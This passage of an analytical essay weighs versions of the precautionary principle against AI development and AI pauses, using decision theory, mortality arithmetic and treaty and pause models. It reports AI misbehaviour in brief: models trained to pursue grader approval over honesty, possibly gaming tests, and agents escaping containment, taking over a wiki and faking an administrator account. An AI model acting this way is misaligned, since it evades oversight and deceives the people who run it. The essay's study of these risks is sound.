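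2. *Trade-offs*: some non-negligible increase in the likelihood of a catastrophe can be exactly offset by making a good ordinary outcome more likely relative to a worse one.
3. *Dominance*: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, don't prefer the other.
4. *Ordering*: preferences rank every pair of acts, and anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.

A series of small exchanges, like the one Stefánsson uses to prove a related result, shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose a government accepts an extra tenth of a percentage point of catastrophic risk for a much better chance of good harvests, and considers the new policy exactly as good as the old one. After 20 exchanges like this, the risk is two percentage points higher. If that increase counts as "sufficiently more likely", the precaution condition ranks the last policy below the first. But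 each policy was as good as the one before, so the last should be as good as the first.

Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* points out that Peterson's theorem doesn't show that the principle contradicts itself. The precaution condition never requires anyone both to adopt and to reject the same policy. The contradiction appears only when someone also accepts the other three conditions. A remedy can therefore escape Sunstein's charge of self-defeat even if the person choosing it accepts all four conditions and so contradicts themselves. This is why the consistency requirement can't answer Peterson. A defender of the principle has to reject one of his conditions, as the lexical model does by keeping the ordering and giving up the trade-offs.

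Boyer-Kassem makes three objections to the theorem. The first is that Peterson assumes people can list the possible outcomes of each act, when the principle may matter most where they can't. Nobody expected the chemicals in refrigerators to damage the ozone layer, for example. Peterson replied in 2017 that the theorem only needs comparisons of likelihood to exist, even if nobody knows how to make them. His reply helps more with unknown likelihoods than with unimagined outcomes. Stefánsson concedes that the framework doesn't model decisions by people who know that their list of outcomes is incomplete, but adds that nobody has formulated a plausible and precise rule for such decisions, cautious or otherwise.

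Boyer-Kassem also objected that the trade-offs condition requires a common measure of value, which the principle rules out. If catastrophes are so bad that no ordinary benefit makes up for them, nothing can "exactly offset" an increased risk. In reply, Peterson suggested that a person who may choose one of two incomparable options may also choose the other. He admitted that this rule is controversial and offered it mainly to suggest that the right rule, whatever it is, would lead to a similar theorem. Boyer-Kassem doubted that anyone could prove such a theorem.

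The remaining objection is that Peterson's precaution condition considers only the most likely catastrophe for each act. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways to repair it. To put numbers on the case, suppose one method kills the repair team if any of six devices explodes, each with a chance of 6 percent, and no two can explode together. The other kills the team in only one situation, with a chance of 14 percent. The first method is much more dangerous, with a total risk of 36 percent, but Peterson's condition compares 6 percent with 14 and recommends it. Peterson answered, correctly, that many decision rules give different results when people divide up the possibilities differently, but a rule that recommends the more dangerous repair is still a poor statement of precaution. Stefánsson's better answer is to restrict the condition to choices where each act has only one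 possible catastrophe, which is enough for the theorem.

### The same conflict with weaker assumptions

Steel objects to the trade-offs condition because a regulator who can only sort outcomes into "good" or "catastrophic", and evidence into "some" or "strong", cannot say what would exactly offset an increased risk. Stefánsson therefore weakens the condition so that better prospects need not offset the added risk exactly, but can more than offset it. Someone can be sure that a huge benefit is worth a small added risk without knowing exactly where the two balance. The conflict remains under the weaker condition, and the proof no longer needs dominance.

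Stefánsson then tests two ways of making the principle less absolute. One is to ignore small differences in risk. Suppose a government treats policies as tied if their chances of catastrophe are within 0.1 percentage points of each other, and chooses between tied policies by cost. Policy A has a 2 percent chance of catastrophe and costs $2 trillion, B has a 2.08 percent chance and costs $1 trillion, and C has a 2.16 percent chance and costs $0.5 trillion. The government would prefer B to A and C to B because they are cheaper, but it would prefer A to C because the difference in risk is too large to ignore. A lexical rule with approximate ties would therefore produce another circle with only three realistic options.

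The other way, which resembles Steel's use of a knowledge condition, is to ignore risks below a threshold. This avoids circles, but it can lead a government to approve every item in a set but reject the set as a whole. Suppose the threshold is 1 percent, and each of 20 pesticides greatly improves harvests but has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The government approves each one. Yet even if the pesticides don't interact, the risk from all 20 is about 2 percent, so the government should reject the set. Testing the whole plan solved this problem for ten reactor closures, but here, as Stefánsson notes, the government would have to consider together every chemical for which anyone might ever seek approval, which is impossible.

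Steel accepts that his interpretation of the principle implies Peterson's precaution condition. He told Stefánsson that he takes Stefánsson's results to show which principles of standard decision theory a defender must reject. His position is consistent but uncomfortable for defenders who dismiss absolutist readings of the principle as unfair. If they allow some trade-offs, they need to say which ones, and the results show that two natural ways of doing so have serious drawbacks.

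Rush Stewart's *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* extends both of Peterson's theorems by letting some events be incomparable in likelihood and by replacing preferences with a list of the acceptable options in each choice. Two options can then be acceptable without being equally good or even comparable. His weakened trade-offs condition requires only a single pair of options in which the option sufficiently more likely to cause the catastrophe is still acceptable. The precaution condition rules out any such pair, so the two conditions plainly conflict. This shows that Boyer-Kassem's appeal to incommensurability isn't enough. A defender of the precaution condition has to hold that the riskier option is never acceptable in such a choice, whatever its benefits.

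Stewart suggests reversing the order of the lexical rule, so that trade-offs come first and caution second. His rule keeps every option that maximizes expected utility under at least one reasonable set of probabilities, then selects the one whose expected utility is highest under the most pessimistic set. If there is only one reasonable set, this is ordinary expected utility maximization. In the geoengineering example, if the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, waiting has an expected cost of $3 trillion and the full program $4 trillion, so Stewart's rule ranks waiting above the full program and the lexical rule does the opposite. The shared program has a lower expected cost than either, at $2.5 trillion.

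Caution matters more when the probabilities are uncertain. Suppose the earlier measure, which costs $1 billion, would avert a loss of $100 billion, but scientists can only place the probability of that loss between 0.1 and 10 percent. Doing nothing is best at the low end and acting is best at the high end, so both options pass the first stage. On the most pessimistic estimate, doing nothing has an expected cost of $10 billion and acting costs $1 billion, so the rule recommends acting. A government that followed the rule would not have to wait for better estimates, as Steel's meta-precautionary principle requires, or treat any catastrophe as worse than every finite cost.

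## Choosing a version for AI and counting the cost of delay

Slowing AI research, like geoengineering, might turn out as badly as the danger it is meant to prevent. In *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability*, Stewart uses a slowdown as an example of a choice whose effects are extremely hard to foresee, since it might help prevent human extinction or might delay great improvements in the lives of millions. Anyone who defends a slowdown with the precautionary principle needs a version of the principle that calls for precautions against AI development but not against the slowdown.

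The first step is to choose a safety target. The one from the carbon tax example also works here: nothing a government does or permits should severely harm many millions of people. An AI system could do harm on that scale, and so could a law that stops people from building one. Because this case depends on numbers, from here on "many millions" means at least ten million.

### Three versions worded for AI

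1. *Possibility version*: if it is possible that developing more capable AI will severely harm many millions of people, restrict its development.
2. *Plausible-mechanism version*: if a scientifically plausible mechanism leads from developing more capable AI to severe harm to many millions of people, restrict its development.
3. *Irreversible-loss version*: if a scientifically plausible mechanism leads from developing more capable AI to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over civilization, restrict its development.

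The irreversible-loss version requires the same quality of evidence as the plausible-mechanism version, but it does not apply to any disaster humanity could recover from, even one that killed a billion people.

The possibility version is as useless for AI as it was for climate policy, because slowing AI by a single day could make the cure for some future plague arrive a day too late.

### The evidence for a mechanism

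The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, describes a mechanism by which it could cause human extinction. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that AI far more capable than people will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that building such a system would therefore be lethally dangerous. They expect extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. A regulator has to decide whether each step is scientifically plausible, but doesn't have to agree that extinction is likely.

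AI has already passed the human level in some narrow fields. Bensinger and colleagues note that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. AI could also speed up its own improvement by taking over AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this possibility at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

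The best evidence about wrong goals comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores each attempt at a task and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A model might learn to pursue high scores instead of what its developers want. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell the difference from the model's behavior.

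Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore separated the two. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training, and trained them further on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave the models a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

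| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A broken promise about code is far less serious than a catastrophe, and companies put the models they release through safety training. But the experiment supports a claim that used to rest mostly on argument, that ordinary training can produce an aim the developers did not intend and more of the same training can strengthen it. The experiment also suggests that tests may miss such an aim, because a model that pursues a grader's approval will tend to do well on anything it recognizes as a test.

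There is much less evidence for the last step, from a wrong goal to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment (aims at odds with what the developers intend) is very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice. The report lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and that dangerous tendencies may appear suddenly as models grow. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

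METR also reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, although it redacted nothing. Still, if limited ability is mainly what keeps the models safe, they will become less safe as companies make them more capable.

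Some misbehavior has already occurred outside the laboratory. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counts three major incidents in which AI agents got out of the closed environments meant to contain them and took unauthorized actions. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on their tasks together. They also made an account under an administrator's name, with a Cyrillic letter in place of the matching Latin one. Moody considers the word "rogue" unhelpful because it treats software as a person. That is a fair warning against reading a desire for power into the incidents, but the mechanism requires only that a system get around its restrictions while working toward some goal, as these agents did.

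In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They expect people to trust a system with important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work, so a system that badly misreads its instructions would fail early. The o3 experiment is some evidence against this, because a system that pursues approval could pass the early trials and misbehave later, when nobody is grading it. But nobody has seen a system do that and cause anything close to a catastrophe.

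The specialists who worry most about AI also admit how little they can measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent". There are no settled methods for finding out whether a powerful system would try to seize control, and a good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to game the test. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), says he thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. A sceptic could reply that nobody has built these future systems and the science barely exists, so the worry is still only a possibility, even if it is described in some detail.

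That seems too harsh. By Resnik's criteria for plausibility, the mechanism is coherent and has analogies and a few small precedents. The chain from a dollar-a-ton carbon tax to nuclear war has no such support. But the AI mechanism is far less well supported than global warming, which has physics behind it. AI development therefore triggers the plausible-mechanism version, but less clearly than greenhouse gas emissions do. It probably triggers the irreversible-loss version too. That version also requires that people never regain control, but a system able to defeat organized human resistance once could plausibly prevent a second attempt.

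A regulator who accepts this evidence has set a fairly low standard and has to accept evidence of the same quality against a slowdown.

### What a year of delay costs

Some dangers of a slowdown, such as rivals overtaking the countries that slow down or conflict over enforcement, depend on its design. But every slowdown that works delays the benefits of more capable AI.

Researchers have already measured a few benefits of AI. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues found that radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it. The trial didn't measure survival, and a 12 percent fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not statistically significant. Suppose, generously, that such screening would prevent a tenth of the world's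 roughly 670,000 breast cancer deaths each year. Delaying it everywhere for a year would then lead to about 67,000 deaths, which is terrible but far below ten million. Slowing work on more capable models wouldn't cause this delay, because the screening software already exists.

The very large estimates depend on benefits that nobody can measure yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make AI risk a serious subject, has since made the strongest case that delay kills. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes. That is about 62 million a year, and superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging. A simple estimate of what a slowdown costs is

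deaths from delay = 62 million × *s* × *y*,

where *s* is the share of all deaths that the new treatments would eventually prevent each year, and *y* is the number of years by which the slowdown delays them.

| Share of deaths prevented (*s*) | Deaths per year of delay | Delay that costs ten million lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 62,000 | 161 years |
| 1% | 620,000 | 16 years |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 19 months |
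| 50% | 31 million | 4 months |
| 97% | 60 million | 2 months |

The last row uses Bostrom's own assumption about how far mortality would fall. The result depends mostly on *s*, the share of deaths prevented, because demographers know the number of deaths per year quite well, while reasonable estimates of *s* can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

A gradual rollout doesn't reduce the number of deaths from the delay. Suppose the treatments would prevent 1 percent of deaths in their first year, 2 percent in their second, and so on up to 10 percent in the tenth year and every year after that. Starting a year late would then fail to prevent 1 percent of annual deaths in each of ten years, or 6.2 million deaths in all, the same number as if the full benefit had come at once.

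The value of *y* is also uncertain and may be smaller than the length of the slowdown. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of human level would reduce mortality quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach people around the world. If trials limit how soon treatments arrive, slowing AI research by a year may delay them by only a few months. Specialized AI or ordinary medical research might also find some of the same treatments. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence, waiting 50 years for superintelligence might be sensible.

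### Bostrom's argument for accepting the risk

Bostrom compares our position on AI to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will kill them later. On this view, the world without superintelligence isn't a safe baseline, because everyone now alive will die in it.

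The simplest form of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. With a probability *x* that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

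which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. The assumption of 1,400 years does most of the work here. If superintelligence would raise the average only to 60 years, launching is worthwhile only if the risk is below 33 percent.

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe from launching today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the annual death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch. Bostrom shows that life expectancy is highest with a delay of

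*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or with no delay if this is negative. Waiting a little longer helps as long as the fall in AI risk outweighs the deaths in the meantime. Bostrom takes *m*₀ to be 1/40, or 2.5 percent, and *m*₁ to be 1/1,400. Suppose that launching today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and that each year of safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. The best delay is then about eight months, but it is very sensitive to the inputs:

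| Change to the example | Best delay |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| Initial risk of 10% instead of 20% | None |
| Initial risk of 50% instead of 20% | 9 years |
| 60 years of life after superintelligence instead of 1,400 | 11 years |
| Death rate of 0.8% before superintelligence instead of 2.5% | 11 years |

The change in the last row corrects the model's death rate. The model treats an average of 40 remaining years as if 2.5 percent of people died each year, but the actual rate is about 0.8 percent (62 million deaths among about 8.2 billion people), because most people are young enough to have a much lower risk for now. The model therefore counts roughly three times too many deaths during a short wait. The corrected delay is slightly too long, because the people alive today will face higher risks as they age, but it is still far longer than eight months.

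In Bostrom's later models, caring less about the distant future usually favors a longer delay, and expecting life to be much better after superintelligence favors a shorter one. Giving priority to the worst off also tends to favor a shorter delay, because the old and the sick lose most from waiting. In most of the models, the best delay is still no more than a few years. Bostrom advises moving quickly to build a system capable enough to be superintelligent, then waiting before deploying it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), because waiting is most useful when researchers can study the system itself.

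All of this counts only the interests of people already alive. If future generations count too, extinction is a much greater loss, and Bostrom notes that even very long delays can then be worthwhile. In a comment on an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent under present circumstances.

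These objections may well defeat the case for hurrying, but they don't eliminate the deaths from delay, which are all the consistency test considers. As with the carbon tax, the regulator asks at this stage only whether a plausible mechanism leads from the slowdown to severe harm to ten million people, and gives the slowdown no credit for the catastrophe it might avert.

If lives lost through delay count as harm, anyone who accepts the case against AI should probably accept that delay could be catastrophic too. That case assumes that AI will become far more capable than people at research and planning. Such a system could plausibly find treatments that prevent a sixth of all deaths, in which case a one-year delay would result in ten million deaths. This argument requires only that success be plausible, not likely, so it holds even though a system with the wrong goals might cure no one. Few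 people except the most pessimistic would deny that success is plausible. Sceptics who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology can dismiss both the takeover and the cures, but then they have no catastrophe to justify the slowdown.

### Whether a late benefit is a harm

A defender of the slowdown can still deny that these deaths are harms. If someone dies of cancer in 2035, a government that slowed AI in 2027 didn't give them the cancer or take away anything they had. They are no worse off than if nobody had invented computers. If every missed benefit counted as a harm, a government that declined to double its medical research budget might count as having caused a catastrophe.

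The opposite answer is that an action harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If the treatment would have come in 2034 without the slowdown, the patient died because of the slowdown. The test applies only to what a remedy changes, and the remedy here is to stop companies from doing research they would have paid for themselves. Declining to spend money isn't part of that remedy, so this answer doesn't make every unfunded project a catastrophe.

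The two answers use different baselines. The denial compares the world under a slowdown with the world today, in which people already die of cancer. The opposite answer compares the world under a slowdown with what would happen if AI research went ahead. An AI catastrophe is a harm on either baseline, so a regulator who compares everything with today is not obviously inconsistent. But a baseline should also give acceptable results in other cases, and this one does not.

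A government would clearly do harm if it banned a tested vaccine for a year during an epidemic that kills 100,000 people a month. But deaths would continue at the same rate as before, so nobody would be worse off when measured against conditions on the day before the ban. That baseline would also make the carbon tax almost free, because the world would be much richer in 2050 than today even with the tax. Steel instead estimates the tax's cost relative to an economy without it.

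Using today's world as the baseline is also open to an old objection. In a 2020 encyclopedia entry, Munthe describes critics who think the precautionary principle can avoid paradox only by arbitrarily exempting the status quo from scrutiny, even though the status quo may be very dangerous. Munthe replies that the principle can apply to keeping things as they are, like any other option, and that both precaution and the lack of it have moral downsides. A regulator who refuses to count deaths from delay can't give this reply, because they are exempting the status quo just as the critics describe.

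Steel in particular can't easily dismiss these deaths, because he holds that regulating is itself an act. A law that slows AI stops willing researchers from developing treatments that willing patients would use. Passing such a law is more like taking a rope from a rescuer than like failing to help someone who is drowning.

Steel's point doesn't settle the matter by itself, because an action can withhold a benefit without doing harm. A city that closes a free concert acts, but hardly injures the people who wanted to hear it. In the rope case, by contrast, the victim would otherwise have lived. The patients are in the victim's position only if the AI treatments are real.

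This may explain why a delayed vaccine seems like a harm and a delayed AI cure does not. Scientists have tested the vaccine, while the cure is a guess about a machine that doesn't exist yet. But the knowledge condition already accounts for that difference in evidence. A regulator who thinks the cures are too speculative should say so, then check whether the AI takeover is any less speculative. It seems best to count deaths from delay as harms and use the knowledge condition to decide which of them matter.

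### The result under each version

The table considers delay alone, leaving aside how a government enforces a slowdown and how other countries respond.

| Version | AI development | Delay, if late benefits count as harms | Delay, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Triggers the version | Triggers it | Triggers it, through other possible disasters |
| Plausible-mechanism | Triggers the version | Triggers it, unless the delay is very short | Does not trigger it |
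| Irreversible-loss | Triggers the version | Does not trigger it, unless the delay is very long | Does not trigger it |

Under the plausible-mechanism version, the length of a safe delay depends on the largest share of deaths that the regulator thinks the treatments could plausibly prevent. If that share is 10 percent, a slowdown can delay treatments by a year and a half while the resulting deaths stay just below ten million. If it is 50 percent, the delay must be shorter than four months. This version can therefore support a short slowdown but counts against one that lasts for years.

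The irreversible-loss version avoids the problem because deaths from disease, however many, are neither human extinction nor a permanent loss of human control. Bostrom mentions that delay could still lead to extinction, since superintelligence might have protected people from some other danger. But this would require a threat that could kill everyone, that struck during the delay, and that AI would have stopped in time. The possibility is therefore a weak argument against a delay of a few years, though a stronger one against a delay of a century.

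This version's harm condition counts the deaths AI might cause but not the deaths delay might cause, so it may seem chosen to protect the remedy, since both are equally final for the people who die. Someone who cares about future generations can reasonably answer that extinction would prevent all of them from existing and a year of delay would not. Someone who shares Bostrom's focus on existing people can instead compare the number of deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, as many as die from all causes in 130 years. If the harm condition were one billion deaths from any cause, extinction would still meet it, but a delay would have to last 16 years to do so, even if superintelligence would prevent every death. Extinction and a short delay therefore still differ when all deaths count equally.

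A numerical threshold also corrects a flaw in the irreversible-loss version. A permanent ban on advanced AI could lead to billions of deaths without causing extinction or loss of control, so under that version the deaths alone would never make the ban fail the consistency test. Under either version, a government still has to count deaths from delay when it chooses among the slowdowns that pass. Efficiency therefore favors the shortest slowdown that reduces the danger enough.

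## Putting an AI pause through the test

The longer a pause lasts, the more people die of diseases AI might have cured. A pause can also do harm if rivals keep working while one developer stops, if unused computing power piles up, or if governments fight over who has really stopped. How serious these dangers are depends on who pauses and what ends the pause, so a regulator has to test each kind of pause separately.

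### Three kinds of pause

A *solo pause* is a pause by one company or country that continues regardless of what others do. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) describes a simple way to impose one. The government would order AI companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers, leaving none for training better models. The project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios about AI, considers this a stopgap. Companies have done much less on their own. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

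An *international halt* would stop every country together. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
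|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring, with approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³, to improve a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed limit of 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running without a break would need about two years to reach the limit, so small hidden clusters could not reach it quickly.

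Governments would look for existing chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to the chips. The United States and China would lead the treaty's council, and each could veto its decisions.

Limits on computing power would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, in about five and a half years someone could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 with fewer than 10²² operations, without needing permission. The treaty would therefore also ban research into better training methods. Its members would check compliance through whistleblower programs and interviews with researchers, which is feasible because perhaps only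 thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. People could keep using existing models and developing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The halt might last for decades, until developers could show that they knew how to build superintelligence safely.

A *timed pause* is a pause by the leading country that ends before a rival catches up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. If China were about to take the lead, American companies would speed up again. The group guesses that using this time under strict risk limits could cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent.

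Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects pauses but agrees that time is valuable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, and wants to gain that time by slowing development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

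### How long a leader can stop

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to calculate how long a leading country could pause before a rival six months behind overtook it. The model covers the *takeoff*, the period between AI that can do all programming and AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months.

The follower advances partly through its own research, at a rate *a*, and partly by copying the leader, which closes a fixed share *d* of the gap *G* between them each month. If the leader stops and these rates stay the same, the follower catches up after

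*T* = (1/*d*) × ln(1 + *dG*/*a*) months.

This is longer than the original lag, because the follower has less to copy as the gap shrinks. In the full model, where research also speeds up over time, a leader six months ahead can stop for 12 months.

That result is less informative than it looks. Gan takes both the six months and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project, then calculates that they are consistent if the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from copying, a share nobody has measured. A follower that copied nothing but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Scher and colleagues expect an American pause to gain only about six months. A government that relied on the 12-month figure could fall behind halfway through its pause.

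Gan also calculates the chance of a catastrophe under different policies. In these pauses, capability research stops and safety research continues.

| Policy | If the first country to finish ends the other's danger | If both countries continue until they finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause by the leader | 29% | 94% |
| 24-month pause by both | 7% | 79% |

The choice between the two columns matters more than the choice of policy. The middle column relies on the assumption that whoever finishes first can protect the world from the other country's AI, and Gan is explicit that this is an assumption, not a result.

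The figures also depend on the AI Futures Project's judgment that a full-speed takeoff in one country has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Other estimates are much lower. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) mentions surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

### What builds up during a pause

Gan assumes in both models that computing power doubles every six months whether or not anyone uses it for research, and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A leader that stops for a year therefore restarts at twice its earlier speed. After a three-year stop, it restarts at eight times its earlier speed, and Gan's equations give a takeoff of less than four months instead of 18. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that international agreements could leave a lot of computing power idle, which could make takeoff very fast if the agreements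 broke down.

A fast restart is not always worse. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan separates the danger of operating a model, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of each step to a stronger model. A 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing during it, because the extra computing power carries the lab through the most dangerous stages more quickly. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the lab spends the year operating a more dangerous model.

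This result holds only if a step is equally dangerous however quickly the lab takes it, which seems doubtful. Safety teams with four months to examine a series of new models will probably miss problems that they would have found in 18 months. Gan acknowledges that if danger rises more than in proportion to speed, catching up could make a pause harmful.

Growing computing power also makes an agreement harder to keep. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of a mutual pause, it needs 12 months to catch the leader. After two years of honest compliance, it needs only 5.7 months, although the gap between the countries hasn't changed. The leader has to detect the cheating and respond within that time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan sets the cost of the necessary monitoring against what each country gains from the agreement, and finds that cooperation can last until month 18.9. The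 date is very sensitive to the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has equal computing power and copies nothing | Never possible |

Gan chose the monitoring cost and the value of winning for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. With the scenario's own catastrophe risks in place of the illustrative ones, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, restarting the race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat, so its threat to restart isn't credible.

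Deterring cheats is also a fairly weak standard. With just enough monitoring to deter the follower at the start, a secret advance would still succeed 68 percent of the time. A government worried about extinction would surely want better odds and would have to pay for more monitoring to get them.

### Whether a year of safety research is enough

In a paper on deadlines, Gan asks what a regulator can promise if a rival is 12 months from catching up. The regulator wants to keep the chance of catastrophe below roughly 5 percent in any month, without delaying any new ability by more than 12 months. The lab pauses development, moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety research, and then carries out the same development it would have done at full speed.

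At the end of a full-speed takeoff, the danger is about 24 times the ceiling. In the model, each month of safety research during the pause lowers all later danger by about 17 percent, or 0.186 on a logarithmic scale. The pause therefore has to last

ln(24.4) / 0.186 ≈ 17.2 months,

which is more than the lead allows.

In another case, Gan assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, but that half of what researchers learn from the earliest models no longer applies to the last ones. An immediate pause would then have to last 35.5 months, because it would come too early to benefit from the higher productivity and much of what researchers learned during it would not apply to the last models.

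A 12-month pause fails to keep the monthly danger below the ceiling, but under the original assumptions it cuts the total chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 15 percent. Under the less favorable assumptions, it cuts the chance to 30 percent if it starts at once and to 27 percent if it starts in month nine. The lower figure for the later start gives some support to Amodei's view that research on stronger models can be more useful, although the gain from waiting is small.

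The lab can also keep the ceiling without a longer pause. After a year of growth in computing power, it can repeat its original research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. If it uses the rest for safety research, it keeps both promises even if that research is only 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. Customers would then get no service until the takeoff ended.

All of this depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. Gan infers it by taking the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent and treating that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause. If the true productivity is less than 57 percent of the inferred figure, no policy in the model can keep both promises.

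### Conflict over enforcement

Scher and colleagues would enforce their treaty first through diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could take other action to disrupt a superintelligence project. The draft compares the danger of a country outside the treaty building even one superintelligent system to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange, and a government that believed this might well bomb a data center.

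Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a wider war. But neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, and a strike on a data center in a country that did could escalate. There is no direct evidence of how such a country would respond. Still, governments have attacked facilities to stop a dangerous technology, and they have retaliated for attacks on their territory, so the path from enforcing a pause to nuclear war has about as much support as the path from a misaligned AI to a takeover. A regulator who accepts one can hardly reject the other as too speculative.

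Advocates of a halt can say that an AI race might also cause a war. Scher and colleagues warn that new abilities could undermine nuclear deterrence and tempt a country to strike first. This is a good reason to prefer a halt overall, but preventing wars doesn't help a remedy pass the consistency test.

### The verdicts

As with the carbon taxes, a remedy that passes may still be ineffective.

| Remedy | Possibility version | Plausible-mechanism version | Irreversible-loss version |
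|---|---|---|---|
| Solo pause by a leading country | Fails | Fails, unless the rival's danger would be the same anyway | Fails, with the same exception |
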